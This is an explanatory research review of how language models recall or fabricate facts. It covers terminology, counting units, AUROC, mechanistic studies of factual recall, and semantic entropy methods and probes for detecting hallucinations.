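# Can a language model's internal activity show how much of an answer is recalled and how much is fabricated?

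## What would it mean to measure retrieval and fabrication?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the internal numbers that store many of the facts in that text. When a question goes beyond what the weights store, the model often answers anyway, just as fluently. Researchers usually call the resulting errors hallucinations. Several groups have searched models' internal activity for signs that distinguish recalled material from fabricated material. Such signs might in principle be used to estimate how much of each answer was recalled and how much was fabricated, though whether the estimate is meaningful would depend on what it counts.

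In an invented example, a user asks a model with no search tool about Albert Einstein and his landlady in Bern. The model replies, "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He failed mathematics as a schoolboy. His landlady in Bern had her birthday on 10 September, and she later published a memoir about her lodger." The first sentence is true, and any large collection of text repeats it many times. The second is false, but people have told the story so often that the model has probably learned it. For the third, suppose that the training text never mentioned the landlady's birthday and that she wrote no memoir, but that 10 September happens to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct.

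Two separate questions apply to each of the four claims: whether it is true, and whether stored knowledge produced it.

| | Stored knowledge produced it | No stored knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Recalled fact (born in Ulm in 1879) | Lucky guess (birthday on 10 September) |
| False | Learned misconception (failed mathematics) | Invented detail (the memoir) |

A fact-checker would pass two claims out of four. Someone measuring recall would also count two, but not the same two. The scores match by coincidence, and a detector that is good at one task may be poor at the other.

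Some studies do not separate all four cells of the table above. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort answers much as the table does, by correctness and by how far the answer depends on the subject named in the question. But they apply the second criterion only to wrong answers, so they put lucky guesses in the same class as recalled facts. They also describe associated hallucinations, which are hard to place in the table. For example, a model may name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because its training text often links the two, even though the text does not say he was born there. The answer comes from a remembered association that does not support it, so anyone computing a ratio of recall to fabrication has to decide how to count it.

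### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two openly downloadable models common in this research, have 32 layers each, so a 40-token reply produces 1,280 hidden states, each thousands of numbers long. Hidden states make up most of the "internal activity" that researchers examine.

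*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the revision at each layer as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, a is what attention contributes, and f is what a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) contributes. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head as fetching relevant information from earlier tokens and adding it to the current one. When the model is about to name Einstein's birthplace, for example, attention can bring forward whatever the earlier layers assembled at the word "Einstein". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024)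 notes that because each part only adds to the running total, a researcher can split any hidden state into the contributions that went into it.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. In random drawing, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the process repeats. Random drawing is one reason the same question can get different answers on different runs.

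Parametric knowledge is information stored in a model's weights during training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) distinguish it from contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt or from documents added to it by a search. In the Einstein reply, the model has no supplied text to copy from, so it either recalls information from its weights or makes something up. The same arithmetic produces both "Ulm" and "10 September", and no number in a hidden state is labeled as memory. If recall and fabrication differ inside the model, researchers have to find the pattern that separates them.

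### Three words that authors use differently

Different papers use "hallucination" for different cells of the table. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, uses it for plausible falsehoods, which include the whole bottom row. The paper also mentions a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as output that has no grounds in the training data or the prompt. Its mathematical results hold for both definitions, but only because they assume that the training text has no errors and so can't be the source of a false statement. Real training text contains the story about Einstein's mathematics, which is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

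Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for the second. They judge hallucination against the training data and the prompt, and reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. Under their definition, a hallucinated statement can also be true.

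Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, use "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad data. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the word only for confident errors that persist under every rewording and decoding setting they try. They call an answer that comes out right on some runs, like the one about sotorasib, a "semantic illusion". Some cases satisfy both definitions. For example,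 Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. From here on, this report uses "confabulation" as Farquhar and colleagues do.

The disagreement over terms is substantial. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite an earlier survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". That word suits the right-hand column of the table if it is defined strictly as a factual statement that the model produces without stored knowledge or supplied text to support it, whether or not the statement is true. By this definition, the landlady's birthday is a fabrication, while the claim that Einstein failed mathematics is a false memory.

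### Counting the units

With those terms fixed, the ratio is easy to write down:

R = recalled factual units ÷ all factual units

The fabricated share is 1 − R if the prompt supplies no text. Otherwise, some units will come from the prompt, and we also subtract their share.

The trouble is that R depends on how a reply is divided into units. Almost every way of dividing the Einstein reply gives a different R, even though nobody disputes where any part of it came from.

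| Unit | Recalled / all | R |
|---|---|---|
| Word (standing in for token) | 14 / 33 | 0.42 |
| Name or date not already in the question | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Claim | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| Claim, with birthplace and birth year split | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| Whole answer, recalled only if every claim is | 0 / 1 | 0 |

Counting words would include words like "was" and "in", which have no factual content on their own. Counting names and dates would miss both the misconception and the memoir, which contain no names or dates. Claims are the natural unit to count, although they have no fixed size.

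*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows how much this matters for systems that check long texts fact by fact. Its sample text puts France in Europe and gives the country's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One earlier system, RefChecker, divides the text into four subject–relation–object triples. Another, VeriScore, divides it into two claims that keep their qualifications. If only the year is wrong, the text scores 3/4 with RefChecker but 1/2 with VeriScore, because one wrong qualification makes the whole claim count as false. Repetition can also inflate the count. A sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies while at Corinthians contains three pieces of information, but a program that attaches the club to each trophy counts four unless it removes the duplicate.

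These systems score truth rather than recall, but a recall ratio would have the same counting problem. The problem matters less in long texts, where errors can average out, than in short replies. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found that the scores of all three systems, including their own, differed from human scores by an average of about 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

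The available signals also apply to different units of text. Brink and colleagues read hidden states at single tokens, such as the last token of a name. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and scored each claim. Kim and colleagues label a whole question for a given model. Combining these readings into one fraction requires first deciding which name belongs to which claim.

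### How researchers infer stored knowledge

Computing the numerator requires knowing which units came from stored knowledge. Nobody can look this up in the weights, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) states that we do not know what knowledge a model actually encodes. Nor can the training data easily settle the question. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for standard quiz collections such as TriviaQA, there is generally no evidence that a model's training text contained all the answers. Researchers therefore test a model's behaviour and infer from it what the model has stored.

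A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares philosophers' reasons for denying that a lucky guess is knowledge. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, because beliefs cohere with other beliefs, while Robert Nozick holds that a guess lacks justification. On either view, a test needs more evidence than a single reply. Rewording the prompt can also change the answer, so a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and a rephrased version with "Hamburg".

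Simhi and colleagues ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. On TriviaQA, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all six answers right for about two thirds of the questions and none right for about 30%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, on either TriviaQA or a harder dataset. A model that gets a question wrong all six times may still have the fact stored, because all six attempts use the same format and a different one might bring the fact out.

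Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test the same facts in different formats. They count a fact as encoded if the model supplies it in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction, such as which club hosted the first gig by Oasis and which band played its first gig at that club. On each task or question, more than half of the model's gradable answers must be right. Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out their reasoning. For a large minority of facts, then, whether the model is judged to have the fact depends on whether researchers require success on just one task or on all four questions.

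Other groups define a known fact differently. Brink and colleagues count a fact as known if any of three prompt formats elicits it, and call this an "operational proxy" for memory. Kim and colleagues find that their labels settle at about ten paraphrases and agree well with labels from a pool of thirty. They also caution that the count of missing facts is always an upper bound, because testing more wordings can change a fact's label from missing to accessible but never the reverse. This caution applies to all such tests. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures how reliably a model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, instead of using written answers, so what counts as known depends on the scoring method.

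All of these tests establish what a model can produce, but measuring the ratio requires knowing what produced a particular statement on a particular occasion. A model can give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the surrounding prompt, in some cases only by adding a request for accuracy. Between about 4 and 14% of the answers became wrong. A detector trained on labels based on what a model can produce also learns the errors in those labels, however thoroughly it analyzes the hidden states.

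### AUROC

Most studies of detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, describes it as the probability that a random positive case, here a fabrication, ranks above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every fabrication scores higher than every supported statement.

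Suppose a detector gives the four Einstein claims fabrication scores of 0.9 for the birthday, 0.6 for the mathematics story, 0.4 for the memoir, and 0.1 for Ulm. The birthday and the memoir are the fabrications. Pairing each of them with each recalled claim makes four pairs, and the detector scores the fabrication higher in three. The exception is the memoir, which scores lower than the mathematics story. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

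Half of the claims are fabricated, but the AUROC of 0.75 does not show that. Counting the claims that score above a cut-off gives a different share for each cut-off, since 0.7 flags one claim in four, 0.5 flags two and 0.3 flags three. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, which matches the true share. But halving every score would lower the average to 0.25 while leaving the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Scores are well calibrated when their size matches real frequencies, and AUROC does not test for this. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction models, warns that an algorithm can separate patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

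AUROC is also, by design, insensitive to how common the positive cases are. Li took criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and varied the proportion of reoffenders from about 8% to 83% while holding the sample size constant. AUROC varied least of the 18 measures compared. Li counts this as a virtue, which it is for comparing detectors, but it means that a detector can have the same AUROC on answers that are almost entirely recalled and on answers that are mostly invented. Estimating the proportion invented therefore requires information beyond AUROC, above all the detector's error rates on similar answers.

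## How does a model recall a stored fact?

To find out whether stored knowledge produced a particular answer, researchers have to follow the computation itself. Much of this work starts from an account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out on two early models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). It divides recall into three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple", they are:

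1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information about Beats Music to the hidden state of "Music", the last token of the name.
2. **Relation.** Attention carries information about "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt, "by".
3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention at "by" reads the hidden state of "Music" and picks out the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

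The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so its processing of "Music" can't depend on what the prompt goes on to ask. The first step therefore has to add many facts about the company at once, and the third step selects one of them.

Geva and colleagues examined what the first step adds by applying the model's final prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens, turns a hidden state into a ranking of tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half at the last token of the name. Setting the feed-forward contributions to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention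 cut it by less than 30%.

The third step has somewhat weaker support. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last token had the model's final answer as its top word. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. But no attention layer produced the answer this way in nearly a third of the prompts, and Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly.

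### Activation patching and attention knockout

The logit lens gives an idea of what information a hidden state contains, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. Researchers test whether it does by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the answer.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call their version causal tracing. They run each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", in three ways:

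- The clean run leaves the prompt intact. The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
- The restored run keeps the noise but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The result is the probability that the restored state brings back:

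indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating this for every token and layer shows which hidden states matter. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers store facts. In support, they edited the weights of one such layer to change individual facts, for example making the model place the Space Needle in Paris. However, Geva and colleagues point to later work in which edits also succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact, so a successful edit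 is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

Attention knockout removes connections between tokens. In each layer, attention gives the current token and every earlier one a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Geva and colleagues set the scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes those tokens' weights exactly 0, so the last token cannot draw on them in that layer. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer. Because information blocked in one layer might get through in the next, they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

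Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. This difference in layers is the evidence that the second step comes before the third.

### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several parts of the model each contribute to the answer, so the three steps are not a single lookup. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the contributions add up, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head raised the score of each possible next word, and split that contribution according to the token it came from.

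Some heads read mainly the subject and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this whatever the prompt asks. One head raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Other heads read mainly the relation and raise the scores of many countries, with no preference for the right one. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward networks at the last token also favour countries in general. In a simplified example with invented scores, the contributions might add up like this:

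| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (the Colosseum) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation (in the country of) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither source is enough by itself. The subject leaves Italy tied with Rome, and the relation leaves it tied with Spain.

If the model has nothing stored about a building, the first row will be close to zero, but the second will still favour countries. The model can then name a plausible country using some of the same parts that help it name the right one. Even when the model recalls a fact, part of the answer's score comes from the relation alone, so adding up contributions wouldn't give a recall share of 100%. The evidence is limited, since Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's top ten.

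### Tests on newer models

Newer models only partly fit the original account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies patching to 17 models and describes four small ones in detail. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, patching had its largest effect in early feed-forward layers, as in the original account. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, it had a larger effect in early attention layers.

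A second test gave a conflicting result. When Choe and colleagues cut those attention layers out of the restored run, the effect barely fell. They attribute this to the cutting method not suppressing attention enough, and a third test, which set each part's output to zero, again pointed to attention. Alternatively, other layers may have compensated for the loss.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found a good deal of such redundancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested which layers have to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process Merkel's name and filled the skipped ones with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

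On average, the subject was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the idea of early enrichment. But nearly every fact needed several layers, and these were often not adjacent. For more than 80% of the 2,000 prompts per model, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the answer. They don't know whether models use this second set in ordinary runs.

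The finished hidden state was often not enough by itself. When the researchers kept it and replaced everything earlier with the Bill Gates version, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. A detector that reads the subject at a single layer may therefore miss part of what the model uses.

### When recall fails

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied similar methods to wrong answers, using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each error, they used the logit lens on the feed-forward contributions at the last token of the subject. If the correct answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they classified the error as a failure of enrichment. If it did, they concluded that the model had retrieved the right attribute but failed to select it, which they call a failure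 of extraction.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Patching supported the division. Enrichment failures depended mostly on lower feed-forward layers at the subject, and extraction failures on upper attention layers just before the answer. (Some features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names also change how much attention the name receives, which could affect extraction.)

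The exact shares are less reliable than the division itself. For Llama-2, the top 1% of the vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "France" might rank that high even if the model has stored nothing about the subject. Some of the errors in the last column may therefore involve facts the model had not stored.

The two kinds of error also differ in how strongly the subject is associated with the wrong answer. In extraction failures, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, at 1.69 against 1.17 on a measure based on the model's input embeddings. These errors resemble the associated hallucinations described earlier, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. In enrichment failures, the subject was only weakly associated with either answer.

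It is less clear whether the model's uncertainty distinguishes the two kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when enrichment fails. But they report slightly lower average entropy for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), which suggests the opposite, since entropy is higher when a prediction is spread over more words.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

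Correct answers can also arise without recall. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate sets of prompts for these cases:

- **Exact recall:** correct answers about well-known subjects that stay stable when the prompt is reworded, with no obvious clue in the name or the wording.
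- **Shortcuts:** stable answers about invented people, about whom the model can't have stored anything.
- **Guesses:** answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that change when the prompt is reworded.
- **Generic text:** ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

Patching and knockout gave different results for each set. In GPT-2 XL they were:

| Prompts | Where restoring a state matters most | Fall in probability when attention to the subject is blocked |
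|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle feed-forward layers, last token of the subject | 80% |
| Shortcuts | No single place | Little or none |
| Guesses | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% |

Only exact recall showed the peak that Meng and colleagues had found. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed the first three sets in roughly equal parts, the average showed the peak even though two thirds of the prompts didn't. Earlier studies may have averaged over such a mixture. Of the 1,209 prompts commonly used to study GPT-2 XL, 510 showed signs of a shortcut and 365 concerned subjects the model was unlikely to have memorised. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that mixing explains the earlier results, and their exact-recall prompts support the main conclusion more strongly than the original data did.

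They also trained a small classifier on the patching results to tell the four sets apart, and it was right 72 to 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This comes close to reading recall directly from internal activity, but the classifier needs patching results for every layer at three tokens, which means at least 144 restored runs per prompt in GPT-2 XL. The sets also came from different sources, with invented names in one and Wikipedia sentences in another, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the kind of prompt rather than recall.

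Shortcuts complicate a ratio of recall to fabrication. If a model gives South Korea as the citizenship of Kye Ji-Su, an invented person, it has learned something about Korean names but has nothing stored about the person. The answer is a fabrication under the strict definition, but it is as stable as a recalled fact.

### Facts stored but out of reach

Enrichment can also fail when the fact is in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew what the training text contained. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, and the sentences always in the same order, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five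 biographies per person, in varied wording and sentence order, a model answered 96.6% correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each attribute from the model's hidden states at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe for a person's employer was only about 2% accurate until just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the birthday, university and other details that came first. When the model had been trained on several varied biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate before the text had stated any attribute. A question usually supplies only the person's name, so the model can answer it only if the fact is tied to the name. A hidden state at the name may therefore show no trace of a fact that the weights contain.

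Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, although they recognised the right answer just as well in multiple-choice form. Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The attention heads they found work only from subject to attribute, so learning that A is B does not help the model recall A from B.

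Sometimes a small hint is enough for a model to recall a fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token made accuracy worse. Some of the corrections could be good guesses, because the hint narrows the possibilities. But the models could also answer most of the corrected questions by reasoning first. And when a model gave equal probability to a correct first token and a wrong one of the same type, it continued more confidently from the correct one.

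Repeating the question may not produce the right answer. *Inside-Out* describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scores identify the right answer perfectly, yet the model is unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts.

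## What does disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, even if none of them is right. The answers should mostly agree if the model has stored the fact and can retrieve it, but random sampling will often produce different answers if it has nothing to recall. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It uses only what the model writes, not its hidden states, so it does not show what inside the model caused the answers to agree or differ.

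### Calculating semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use three steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1, with only the random seed changing.
2. **Grouping.** Another language model checks pairs of answers for entailment, meaning that if one answer is true, the other must be true as well. Two answers share a group if each entails the other.
3. **Entropy.** With p as the share of answers in each group, and the sum running over all groups, the formula is:

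H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and seven answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. Then:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Other sets of ten answers give:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Canberra every time | 0 |
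| Sydney every time | 0 |
| Canberra 7, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and wrongly answers "Sydney" each time, its answers get the same score as ten correct answers of "Canberra". The formula uses only the sizes of the groups of answers, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from an error that the model repeats every time.

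This measure differs from plain entropy by grouping answers with the same meaning. Plain entropy counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. The entailment check takes the question into account, so a single word can match a full sentence. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

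Farquhar and colleagues call the version above discrete semantic entropy. Their standard version replaces the counts with the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer, added up within each group and rescaled to sum to 1. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1, so long answers would get very low probabilities. To correct for this, the researchers average over the tokens, though they admit that doing so has little theoretical justification. The two versions performed about equally well, and the discrete one works even when a company gives access only to a model's text.

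### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple maths problems. They withheld the passages that come with some questions so that the models couldn't look up the answers. They sampled each model's main answer separately at low temperature and used GPT-4 to judge whether it matched the reference answer.

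Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and dataset, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): show the model its sampled answers and ask whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It needed no labelled examples, whereas the classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

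These scores measure how well the method detects wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, because some wrong answers are consistent errors that it isn't meant to catch. The scores may also understate how well it detects fabrication. If a model guesses a birthday correctly but gives nine other dates when asked again, the study counts the high entropy as a false alarm, although the model fabricated the answer. If a model repeats a misconception it learned, such as that Einstein failed mathematics, the study counts the low entropy as a missed error, although the model recalled the answer. Shortcuts can make the scores overstate how well the method detects fabrication, because they produce consistent answers without a stored fact. The study doesn't show how common each case is.

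Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different topics, such as career and family. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each of GPT-4's biographies into claims and write, for each claim, six questions that it could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times. They calculated the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the results over the claim's six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

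Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy detected them better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, after setting aside the most suspicious 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly more accurate results on the rest. Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation, since 18 extra answers per claim comes to 2,700 for the whole set, before any entailment checks. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of its errors came from questions that did not address the point of the claim. The score it gives each claim measures how much the answers disagree, not the probability that the model made the claim up.

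### Predicting disagreement from one hidden state

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden state. Once trained, the probes can estimate it without repeated sampling.

For each training question, the researchers saved the hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They labelled each question as having high or low entropy, choosing the cut-off that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict the label from the hidden state. Training the probe doesn't require the correct answers, because the labels are based on how much the model's own answers disagree.

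Across four datasets and several models, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95 when they used a hidden state near the end of a short answer. They did only slightly worse with the hidden state at the last token of the question, so some information about how much the answers will vary is already present before the model writes anything.

That information may partly be about the type of question. On the biomedical dataset, the probes for Llama-2-7B scored very highly even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues traced this to yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have only two possible meanings, so their entropy can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), and a probe that merely recognises such questions will do well.

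A second test makes it less likely that question type alone explains the probe's estimates. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage reduced the actual semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 and raised accuracy from 26% to 78%. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, and it also fell when the passage was added, even though the probe had never trained on questions with passages. But a low score can't distinguish recall from copying, since either can produce a stable answer.

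Kossen and colleagues also compared how well their probes detect wrong answers with accuracy probes, which are trained on labels of right and wrong. When both were trained on one dataset and tested on others, the semantic entropy probes did better by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model. This may be because an accuracy probe can learn which topics a model is bad at in one dataset, which doesn't help on another. On familiar datasets the two were about even overall, with results ranging from 3 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes to 2 points against them, although accuracy probes did better in most layers and tasks for Llama-2-7B. Neither kind of probe did as well as methods that sample ten answers.

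A later comparison on familiar data favours accuracy probes a little more. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, training and testing the probes on the same datasets. The average AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
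|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The ranking varied by model. On TriviaQA, the accuracy probe beat full semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.844, because many of Qwen's wrong answers had an entropy of almost zero. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.910. Phillips and colleagues recommend such combinations, but their results are mixed. Adding the probe to semantic entropy also helped Gemma on TriviaQA but lowered the AUROC for Llama and Ministral.

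### Consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like Qwen's. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. For four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores were almost inevitable, because they selected the self-consistent errors for showing no disagreement.

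On a set of science questions, wrong answers that varied between repeated attempts became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or increased slightly. They therefore make up a larger share of errors in larger models, and semantic entropy misses them.

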